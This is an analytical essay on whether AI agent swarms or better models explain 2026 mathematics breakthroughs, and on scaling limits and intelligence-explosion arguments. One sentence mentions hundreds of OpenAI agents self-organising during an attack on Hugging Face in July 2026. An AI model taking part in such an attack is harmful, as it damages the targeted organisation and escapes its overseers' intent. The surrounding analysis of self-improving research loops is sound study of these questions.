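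OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it made progress on roughly 9 per cent. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that most problems got a single prompt, with an instruction to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. OpenAI hasn't said which problems the model failed on, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). The three-hour average seems to cover only the successes. If the failures took as long, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computing for each result it published.

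Accounts differ on how many agents did this. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes *Scientific American*, which contrasted the swarm of 10,000 agents with OpenAI's statement that a single agent had produced almost every October result. The Hindustan Times article credits "AI agents" in general. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating the single-agent claim as unverified until others can use the model.

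Even a single agent might run several lines of reasoning in parallel, but the published information doesn't show whether the standard procedure did this. Programmers often guess that ChatGPT Pro runs parallel lines of reasoning and picks the best. However, OpenAI used ChatGPT Pro only as a unit for measuring computing power, and this doesn't show how the internal model used that power.

Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that three hours of ChatGPT Pro comes to between 1 and 20 million tokens, which limits how many agents there could have been. Ten thousand agents would have had at most 2,000 tokens each, too few for serious work on a research problem, whereas a dozen parallel threads would fit easily. By the same estimate, an average October result took about as many tokens as one of the 10,000 agents generated in September.

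At least two results didn't come from the standard procedure, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. One proved part of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, for a special class of geometric objects. The other, the most celebrated result in the release, concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter are complex numbers with a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that the real part is always 1/2, and the October proof shows that it is never above 7/8.

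This limits how far the number of primes below x can stray from the standard estimate. Ignoring smaller factors, the October result gives a maximum error of about x^(7/8), while the Riemann hypothesis would give x^(1/2). For numbers up to 10⁸⁰, those errors are 10⁷⁰ and 10⁴⁰. Leech and colleagues take OpenAI's remark about the procedure to mean that the zeta result needed far more than three hours of computing. So two of the hardest problems in the release seem to have needed something extra, which may have been more time, more agents or more human guidance.

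Leech and colleagues estimate that an average result cost $100 to $1,000, with very wide uncertainty. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost that much, the October effort cost $400,000 to $4 million in total. A broadly similar sum may have paid for one Millennium problem in September and for progress on 372 other problems in October.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The timeline in his letter, which thezvi quotes, covers just under six weeks, from a method OpenAI announced on 6 October to a proof of a more general hypothesis on 16 November. But Alpöge had been doing mathematics with Claude for months and had wanted to solve the problem since he was a student.

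In 1969, Sergei Stepanov found a new proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Such proofs use a function that is zero at every point one wants to count. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so it can have at most 20 different zeros if each occurs five times. In calculus, one can detect repeated zeros by taking derivatives, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative.

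Alpöge says he had them combine two different ideas in a simplified setting, then guided the work to the right version of the real problem. Claude supplied most of the crucial steps after that. A chain of transformations called theta lifts took the place of repeated zeros, and Claude proposed that the chain should have √X links when the argument concerns primes up to X, or 1,000 links for primes up to a million. Alpöge wrote that there were tens of such moments and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

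Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the mathematician isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that he warned his own description of them might make no sense. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) names one gap in his knowledge, the difficult area of higher-rank automorphic forms. So he chose the direction and Claude went well beyond what he knew, though we only have his account of who did what.

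These accounts don't report how many agents or tokens were used, but the size of the proof gives a hint. It fills 17 million lines of Lean code. At ten tokens a line, one agent writing 100 tokens a second would need about 20 days to type the final version, without any thinking or corrections. Either many agents worked on it or ordinary programs generated much of the code. The proof's size is little help in estimating how many agents it took to find the argument.

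Writing a known proof in Lean suits a team because the proof divides into smaller results that agents can work on separately. Anthropic had a team of Claude agents do this for Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. The team finished in a little under two weeks and wrote about six billion tokens, which would have taken one agent nearly two years at 100 tokens a second. This is a large gain in speed on a job that, like the million-move puzzle, somebody had already shown how to divide.

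Other AI attempts to prove the Riemann hypothesis had already failed in 2026. In August, Anthropic reported that an earlier Claude model had failed to prove it but had improved a known bound. OpenAI's September effort also included the hypothesis, as one of the open Millennium problems, but OpenAI announced no proof. That attempt was short, and OpenAI moved agents from it to Navier–Stokes.

Many mathematicians see Alpöge's proof as a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines make discoveries that neither could make alone, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. That may be right, but we don't know what the November version of Claude would have done without him. We can't infer this from the August failure, because by November Claude had probably improved and OpenAI had published its October results.

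### Training models to cooperate

Most of the teams described earlier used models trained to work alone, and engineers assigned their roles through instructions. Instructions change a model's input but not its parameters, so it can fill a role only with habits it learned while working alone.

Understanding AI summarises interviews in which Brown described a different approach at OpenAI. The company now sometimes trains a model in an environment with other agents, gives it tools for messaging them and encourages the agents to reach goals together. This training changes the model's parameters. The model presumably becomes more likely to do whatever helped the group succeed, such as asking for help, reporting a dead end or leaving a task to another agent, without an engineer writing a rule for each case. AlphaZero's designers similarly gave it a method for learning from games instead of a list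 of good moves.

In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 2025 interview, Brown compared the AI models of the time to cavemen, because each worked alone without a civilisation behind it. He thought researchers had relied too much on hand-built arrangements that wouldn't scale. He later said cooperation had been very difficult to train, because earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. When asked what had changed, he mostly said the models had become more general and powerful.

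The trained agents can choose how to organize themselves. During the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents formed teams and divided up the work without being told to.

The teams that did badly in earlier comparisons had no such training. But OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of the same model with and without the training on the same tasks, which would show how much it helps. The Navier–Stokes account also doesn't state whether that model had trained with other agents, although Brown's remarks make it likely.

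### Better models or more agents

The 2026 results go far beyond what earlier models had managed. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI changed both the model and how the agents were organised, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the swarm. The model had been in training only since 28 August, and OpenAI switched to a better version partway through the run.

Suppose an agent using an older model has a one in 100,000 chance of finding a proof. If 10,000 such agents work separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent. If a better model raises each agent's chance to one in 1,000, a single agent will still almost certainly fail, but at least one of 10,000 will almost certainly succeed. In this example, near-certain success requires both the better model and the large number of agents, so it makes no sense to assign each a percentage of the credit.

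The agents in this example send no messages. A swarm's success therefore doesn't show that its members helped one another, because it could come from many separate tries and a reliable way to recognise a proof. OpenAI's groups did share ideas, and the successful group built on a summary of other groups' work and on the Euler solution. Sharing plausibly mattered, but a single agent with the same summary might also have found the proof.

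Brown gives nearly all the credit to the model, saying on the Dwarkesh Podcast, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent." He is the public face of OpenAI's work on cooperating agents, so he has little reason to understate its contribution. But he hadn't seen a smaller run either, so his estimate is an informed guess.

The October release partly supports him. A stronger model produced hundreds of results, using little computing power for each and probably without large teams. Earlier, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported ten new results from an early version of Astra, which used about $2,000 worth of tokens in total. But OpenAI chose the problems in both cases and hasn't published a full list of failures, so we can't calculate how much the newer model improved. And none of the October results shows that a single agent could have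 solved Navier–Stokes.

To separate the two explanations, somebody would have to vary the model and the organisation independently. The problems would need to be new to both models, since a published proof would give the answer away. The roughly 3,600 problems that OpenAI's model failed to crack in October would be a good source. For each problem, an older and a newer model would work in three ways with the same total number of tokens:

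- one agent that works for a long time and keeps notes
- many agents that work separately, with a checker to pick out any correct proof
- many agents that exchange messages

Comparing the two models under the same arrangement would show what the better model added, and comparing the second and third arrangements would show what communication added. The first arrangement would test whether one agent can do the same work given enough time, though only on a modest budget, because nobody can wait 41 years for a single agent. Even teams of 10 and 100 would be informative, and a few hundred problems would give success rates, whereas Navier–Stokes gives only one success.

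Studies outside mathematics have begun to make parts of this comparison. Understanding AI describes a test in the technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 in which 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30 after two hours, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time, which suggests that the extra agents added speed. A September paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley found that teams scored higher on some tests even when single agents had plenty of time and resources. Only a team completed one of the tasks.

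The Microsoft and Berkeley result is closer to a qualitatively new capability than any of the mathematics results. But it is only one task, and a lone agent with better notes or a newer model might finish it. The teams helped most on long tasks where they could check their progress, and proving a theorem is much the same kind of task.

### Mathematics and fields without a checker

The proof checker Lean rejects wrong proofs however many agents produce them, so people don't need to read a whole proof to know that it is valid. The formal statement of OpenAI's zeta result is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition, according to Leech and colleagues, while the paper runs to 199 pages. A mathematician has to confirm that the nine lines state the intended result, and Lean checks the proof.

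This final check by people matters because Lean can't verify that a file's theorem is the famous one. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations with expertise in Lean endorsed the proof of the classical hypothesis the day after the announcement. Nobody had to read the 17 million lines, or a machine-written draft that Alpöge said was more than 250,000 pages long.

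Checkers also help during training. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* points out that answers in mathematics are right or wrong, so models can learn from their mistakes. Easy checking therefore helps both the better model and the larger team, the two rival explanations for the results. Mathematics also needs no new observations, so these results don't address the valid part of the information objection, which concerns facts the existing data can't settle.

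The agents could apparently judge a long argument fairly well without Lean, since OpenAI's swarm had its Navier–Stokes proof before the 17 hours of formalisation. thezvi reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 October manuscripts within days, and that all three lacked a Lean proof. Leech and colleagues count 14 others that needed repairs, which they consider normal in research mathematics. These low numbers are encouraging, though mathematicians had only had a few days to look for mistakes.

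Wrong answers are harder to filter out in other fields. Suppose 10,000 agents each propose a different cause for a disease, and only one is right. A reviewer who recognises the right answer and wrongly accepts just 1% of the others will pass about 100 wrong causes along with the right one. If the number of agents doubles and there is still only one right answer, about 200 wrong causes will get through. The reviewer greatly narrows the search, but a laboratory still has to test the remaining causes.

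Software is probably the closest to mathematics, since tests can catch many mistakes, though they seldom cover everything a user wants. A business plan or a new law is much harder to check, because people may disagree for years about whether it worked. *Understanding AI* suggests that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

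## Would a million copies keep adding capability?

Nobody has repeated the Navier–Stokes effort with 100 agents or with a million, so claims about much larger swarms are extrapolations. In a sceptical extrapolation, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October 2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam concludes that adding agents mostly makes AI faster and does much less to make it more intelligent, by which he means able to solve harder problems.

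Naam is responding to a popular vision of the future. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AI minds that each surpass a Nobel Prize winner in many fields. Some economic models of AI progress rest on generous assumptions about what such a population could do. Naam points out that in Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's illustrative model, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. In a 2026 paper, Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling the research workforce makes AI software improve about 2.6 times as fast.

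Naam compares these assumptions with a ladder of possible returns from adding agents. If output grows in proportion to the number of agents, doubling the output takes twice as many. If it grows as a power of that number, doubling the output takes four times as many agents when the exponent is 0.5, 32 times as many when it is 0.2 and 1,024 times as many when it is 0.1. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount of output. On the curves below that, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, and some of these curves eventually stop rising. Naam thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams points to the bottom two rungs.

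His distinction between faster and harder is useful but not sharp. A problem that would take one agent 41 years is, in practice, beyond that agent, so a swarm that solves it in four days has done something new for anyone who needs the answer.

### From a hundred agents to a billion

Naam draws one chart that goes up to 100 agents and another that goes up to a billion. The unit on the second chart is each curve's own gain from one agent to ten. The table applies the same unit to six simple curves. The first five are illustrations of the ladder, and the sixth follows from Chan and colleagues' assumption.

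| How output grows with the number of agents | Gain by 10 agents | Gain by 100 | Gain by a billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each tenfold increase adds half as much as the last | 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Logarithm | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Power of 0.1 | 1 | 2.3 | 27 |
| Power of 0.5 | 1 | 4.2 | 14,600 |
| In proportion | 1 | 11 | 111 million |
| 2.6 times the output for each doubling | 1 | 25 | about 110 billion |

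With results from up to 100 agents, it is easy to tell the top of this table from the bottom but hard to tell the first three rows apart, because their gains of 1.5, 2 and 2.3 are close together and most team experiments use small samples. By a billion agents, the gain in the third row is more than 13 times the gain in the first. That figure extrapolates over seven more tenfold increases in the number of agents from data covering only two, and Naam says he has less experimental data than he would like.

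The choice of unit causes a second problem when the data are test scores, because scores have a maximum. Suppose one agent scores 30 per cent on a test and ten agents score 40 per cent. One unit is then 10 percentage points, and even a perfect score is only seven units above the single agent's. The pace of research has no such maximum, so a chart that shows both will make the test gains look small however useful the extra agents are. Much of the gap at a billion agents therefore comes from comparing a measure that has a maximum with one that doesn't. This doesn't show that the generous assumptions are right, since nobody has measured those at this scale either.

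The results also depend on the agents used, most of which had learned to work alone. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that current agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but do poorly when they must deal with one another as long-lived peers without a hierarchy. A curve fitted to such agents may flatten because they are bad at cooperating, and training could change that. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* suggests that swarms may be a new regular way of converting computing power into performance, but OpenAI hasn't published the curve that would settle this.

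The best published evidence against Naam comes from *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), the September paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley in which a team solved a task that no lone agent solved. The agents had no assigned roles and communicated through a shared folder. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, a team of k agents solved about as many tasks as 4k agents working separately. The success rate was 8.0 per cent for the communicating agents and 4.6 per cent for the separate ones.

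A fixed factor of four wouldn't change the shape of the curve. A team of 250 would match 1,000 separate agents, a team of 250,000 would match a million, and if returns were logarithmic, every tenfold increase would still add the same amount as before. But Park and colleagues also found that the factor grew with the size of the team. A tenfold increase in a communicating team would then add more than a tenfold increase in separate agents, so the curve would be steeper, though it could still be logarithmic. Their published curve stops at 33 agents, so it has the same shortage of data as Naam's.

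Two other tasks in the paper look more like research. In one, four communicating copies of Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.922 at packing irregular shapes. The best of four separate copies scored 0.893, and the previous record was 0.894. In the other, agents tried to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits. Four communicating copies of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one of 1,957 bytes with 99.4 per cent accuracy. The best human program was 2,461 bytes, and the best from a single agent was 3,160. Both tasks give an exact score after every attempt. Park and colleagues report that separate agents may do better when compute is short or when progress is hard to measure.

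Naam ends by listing things to track and making predictions about a natural experiment in data that Anthropic had just released. A controlled experiment would be more convincing. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. The time is fixed because research also slows down as the easy improvements run out, and in a longer experiment that slowdown would be mixed up with the effect of crowding.

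### Work that has to wait its turn

Some limits on large teams follow from arithmetic. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a job that they can share. If a fraction s of the job has to happen in sequence and N workers split the rest perfectly, the job gets faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours. Five of those hours are steps that must be done in sequence, and the rest can be split evenly among any number of agents. A hundred agents finish in just under 6 hours, about 17 times as fast as one. A million agents finish in 5 hours and a fraction of a second, about 20 times as fast as one, and a billion would save less than a second more.

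The 5 per cent can change, however. People who get more workers often take on bigger jobs, and the sequential part may not grow as fast as the rest. If the job grows to 10,000 hours that agents can share and still has only 5 that they can't, the limit rises from 20 to about 2,000. Faster chips also shorten the sequential part. And Amdahl's law gives only the shortest time in which a team could finish, not whether one agent could finish eventually.

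Research is also harder to scale than manufacturing, because a second factory doubles the output of cars but a second team that makes the same discovery adds almost nothing. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that growth models allow for diminishing returns to researchers but wrongly assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast at any moment. In his example, every engineer alive is sent to a robot factory, and they still can't double its productivity in ten minutes because they have to find, install and test each round of improvements before starting the next.

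Trammell's model therefore adds a second input, "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods people or machines use to divide up research and combine the results. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology. Cursor's redesigned coding swarm is an example of improving the technology, since it organised the same models better and wasted far less of their work.

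He expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share their logs directly. That could cause a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work at once. After that, if methods of coordination improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual forecasts of explosive progress stand. If they improve somewhat more slowly, the explosion comes later, and if they improve slowly enough, AI research settles into a faster but steady pace. Nobody has measured this well enough to know which case applies.

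Trammell also takes shared blind spots seriously, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could in principle give AI teams more variety than any human team has, but copies of today's models have much less.

### Many researchers and a fixed supply of chips

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use computing power. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would happen if the number of AI researchers grew enormously while the supply of chips stayed the same. It uses a standard formula from economics called the CES production function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

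Y = [0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here K is the compute available for research, L is the amount of thinking that goes into it and Y is the pace at which AI software improves. All three equal 1 today. The number ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, more of one input cannot fully make up for a shortage of the other. If L grows without limit while K stays at 1, the term L^ρ shrinks to zero and Y cannot exceed 0.5^(1/ρ). With ρ = −0.2, that limit is 2⁵, or 32 times today's pace.

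The table gives the pace of progress for different values of ρ, with compute fixed at 1.

| ρ | 100 workers | A million workers | A billion workers | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 23.6 | 29.6 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 109 | 313 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 31,600 | none |

The value of ρ makes little difference with a hundred workers, but with a million it determines whether research goes about 6 times or 1,000 times as fast, and a small error in ρ changes the estimate greatly. Returns diminish steeply even in the last row, where a hundred times as many workers make research only ten times as fast.

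Economists' estimates of ρ in other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI has used −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing, to argue that a shortage of compute would soon stop an explosion in AI software. Forethought thinks the true value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, for several reasons. Estimates are higher over longer periods, because firms learn to use whichever input is plentiful. More efficient algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Researchers can also turn to methods that need fewer large experiments. Finally, Forethought finds it hard to believe that even unlimited numbers of perfect researchers could speed up progress only a few times over, as the low estimates imply.

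The last reason rests on judgement and on conversations with AI researchers. The evidence for the formula is also weak. Forethought notes that the underlying studies typically cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, so applying them to a millionfold change is guesswork in either direction. It cautiously gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone could multiply effective training compute 100,000 times within a year.

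One of Forethought's arguments is a stronger case for better models than for more copies. Economists' data describe extra workers of the same quality, whereas AI researchers could also become smarter and think faster. The median guess of eight AI researchers in a survey was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone in a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its typical one. In the table, with ρ = −0.2, the same speedup takes a hundred times as many workers. Eight guesses aren't much evidence, but if they are even roughly right, a modest improvement in quality speeds up progress as much as a huge increase in the number of workers.

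The formula also ignores the compute that the workers use. A million copies run on chips that could have run experiments, so L can grow only if K shrinks or the company buys more hardware. Naam reports that OpenAI came to use 124 times as many tokens per researcher while running only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. A shortage of compute could explain this gap, but so could agents using their tokens to choose better experiments, since the improvement wouldn't show up in a count of experiments.

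### Logarithmic scores and what they cost

Test scores tend to rise roughly with the logarithm of the compute a model uses to answer. In the repeated-sampling experiments by Brown and colleagues, DeepSeek's score on software issues came close to this pattern. It rose by about 20 percentage points per tenfold increase in tries between one try and five, and by about 16 points per tenfold increase between five and 250.

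The cost per point rises steeply. Five tries at all 300 issues cost about $11, so each of the first extra percentage points cost around 65 cents. At the same price per try, going from five tries to 250 would cost about $540 more, or $20 a point. But each point is three more issues fixed, and few programmers would fix three bugs for $20. The extra tries are therefore still a bargain for the customer, despite sharply diminishing returns, provided that a test suite can pick out the fixes that work.

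The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that such curves are steep in training too. Under the scaling law that OpenAI published in 2020, halving a model's prediction error takes about a million times as much computing power. Models have nevertheless become far more useful while that error fell only modestly, so it is a poor measure of how much the extra computing power helped.

Chess shows how the answer depends on the way capability is measured. Players' strength is usually expressed as an Elo rating, and a 400-point lead means that the stronger player's expected score is ten times the weaker player's. Suppose each doubling of compute adds 50 points to a program's rating. Eight doublings, or 256 times the compute, then add 400 points. The rating grows only with the logarithm of compute, but the ratio of the program's expected score to a fixed opponent's grows tenfold with every eight doublings,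 which is a power law with an exponent of about 0.4.

Measuring capability by task length can give a third answer. In the million-move puzzle, one more vote per step made the feasible task about a thousand times longer. By contrast, a count of solved problems depends on how many problems of each difficulty exist, and an open problem needs to be solved only once. The phrase "diminishing returns" therefore means little without a specified measure.

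### When a small lead is enough

Naam made a version of this argument in an earlier essay. He reasoned that designing a mind twice as intelligent is probably much more than twice as hard. If the difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only an AI 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that this can't be literally right, since the AI could copy itself and get one 100 per cent as intelligent. The sensible reading is that each further improvement requires more computing power, which an AI or its owners might be able to supply.

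Gwern then argues that small gains can have large effects. Shipping companies earn a profit of only a few per cent, so one that removed the last 1 or 2 per cent of waste from its routes would have a major advantage over its rivals. A racer can win by a fraction of a second. The result of such contests depends on the gap between competitors, so a tenfold increase in compute may be enough to win even if it barely raises a score.

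His chess example shows how repetition magnifies an advantage. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and the best program in 2016 was rated about 3358. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of 94 per cent in each game. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time.

But 476 rating points is a very large lead, and a player with a smaller one needs many more games to win reliably. A player who wins 55 per cent of games wins a five-game match only 59 per cent of the time, a 101-game match about 84 per cent of the time and a 1,001-game match almost always. This is Condorcet's voting calculation again, and it likewise fails if the results depend on one another. So a slight edge should matter much more to a trading firm that makes thousands of separate bets than to a government that faces one crisis.

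Gwern also points to animal brains. A cat has about 760 million neurons and a person about 86 billion. Each added neuron surely brought less than the one before, but the total effect on the world was enormous. This is good evidence that diminishing returns needn't be weak, but poor evidence for swarms, because 113 cats have as many neurons in total as one person and still can't do what a person can.

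A threshold can have a similar effect even without a rival. Making a drug slightly less toxic may turn it from useless into a treatment for millions of people. An attacker needs only one way into a computer system. If a million agents raise the chance of success on such a task from 1 per cent to 30 per cent, the gain per agent is tiny, but success becomes 30 times as likely.

### Copies that improve the model

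A swarm of AI researchers might matter most because it could design a better model to replace its members. It could do this even if a million copies of today's model are only a little better than a thousand at solving hard problems. Bostrom's idea of indirect reach works the same way. In one of his models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

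In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth like this could last. He argues first that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Rapid growth often stops, but a well-known model from 1960 extended the population trend of its day and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

Thorstad then argues that good ideas become harder to find because the easy ones are found first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up its pace of improvement only by spending far more. Thorstad thinks this difficulty comes from the problems themselves rather than the people working on them, so AI systems doing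 research would face it too.

His objection about bottlenecks resembles Amdahl's law. If a tenth of the steps in a process can't go faster, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast, and mines, factories and power stations won't suddenly run thousands of times more efficiently. Chips also face physical limits, since the smallest parts of a transistor are already only about ten atoms wide. He also cites a study that found that linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs came from exponential growth in computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33 million times in fifty years, but hardly anybody would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

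The last objection depends heavily on the measure, as chess ratings show. The others are harder to dismiss. They count strongly against growth that continues through many thousandfold increases, but most of them don't rule out a burst that ends after one or two tenfold increases, which could still be dangerous. *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply by Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author, makes a related distinction between a strong and a weak version of the hypothesis. It argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend.

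Diminishing returns don't settle even the strong version. Suppose doubling the number of AI researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast. Suppose also that each doubling in the efficiency of AI software lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, but makes the next doubling 1.3 times as hard. Each doubling then arrives about 1.15 (1.5/1.3) times as fast as the last. If each doubling instead makes the next 1.8 times as hard, progress slows by about a sixth each time. Extra researchers bring diminishing returns in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the speedup from doubling them exceeds the increase in difficulty.

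If progress depended on the logarithm of the number of researchers, rising difficulty would easily outpace the gains from adding copies. Going from one million copies to two million would speed up progress by only 5 per cent, and any steady rise in difficulty greater than that would slow the loop down. The loop's prospects therefore depend heavily on whether Naam's curves describe research or only test scores. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimated in September 2026 that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

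The same point was central to a discussion of the reply to Thorstad. The co-author asked readers to imagine a talented researcher called Ava and a machine that duplicates her. The copies would at first have no new ideas or training, but they could retrain, while a company hiring ordinary people instead would have to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The co-author therefore expects research output to grow roughly in proportion to the number of copies. A commenter accepted this for a couple of copies but thought a large company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory".

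The co-author is right that copies needn't all answer the same question, so the poor returns from voting don't directly apply. Ten Avas could run ten different experiments. But the millionth Ava needs a useful experiment that none of the other 999,999 has thought of, which is harder because she thinks the way they do.

Evidence from inside Anthropic has recently begun to appear. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that the testing organisation METR found that by October 2026 the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports METR's guess that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up that began in late 2025. Sceptics replied that Anthropic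 had removed much of the data from the public report, and that its spending on compute was growing even faster than its models' abilities.

If METR is right, AI has already begun to speed up the work that produces better AI. A single doubling of the pace could be a one-time gain from a useful new tool, whereas a self-sustaining loop would keep raising the pace without requiring ever-larger purchases of chips. METR's figure also combines the effects of running more copies of Claude and of each copy being better, which can't be separated because both changed over the same period.
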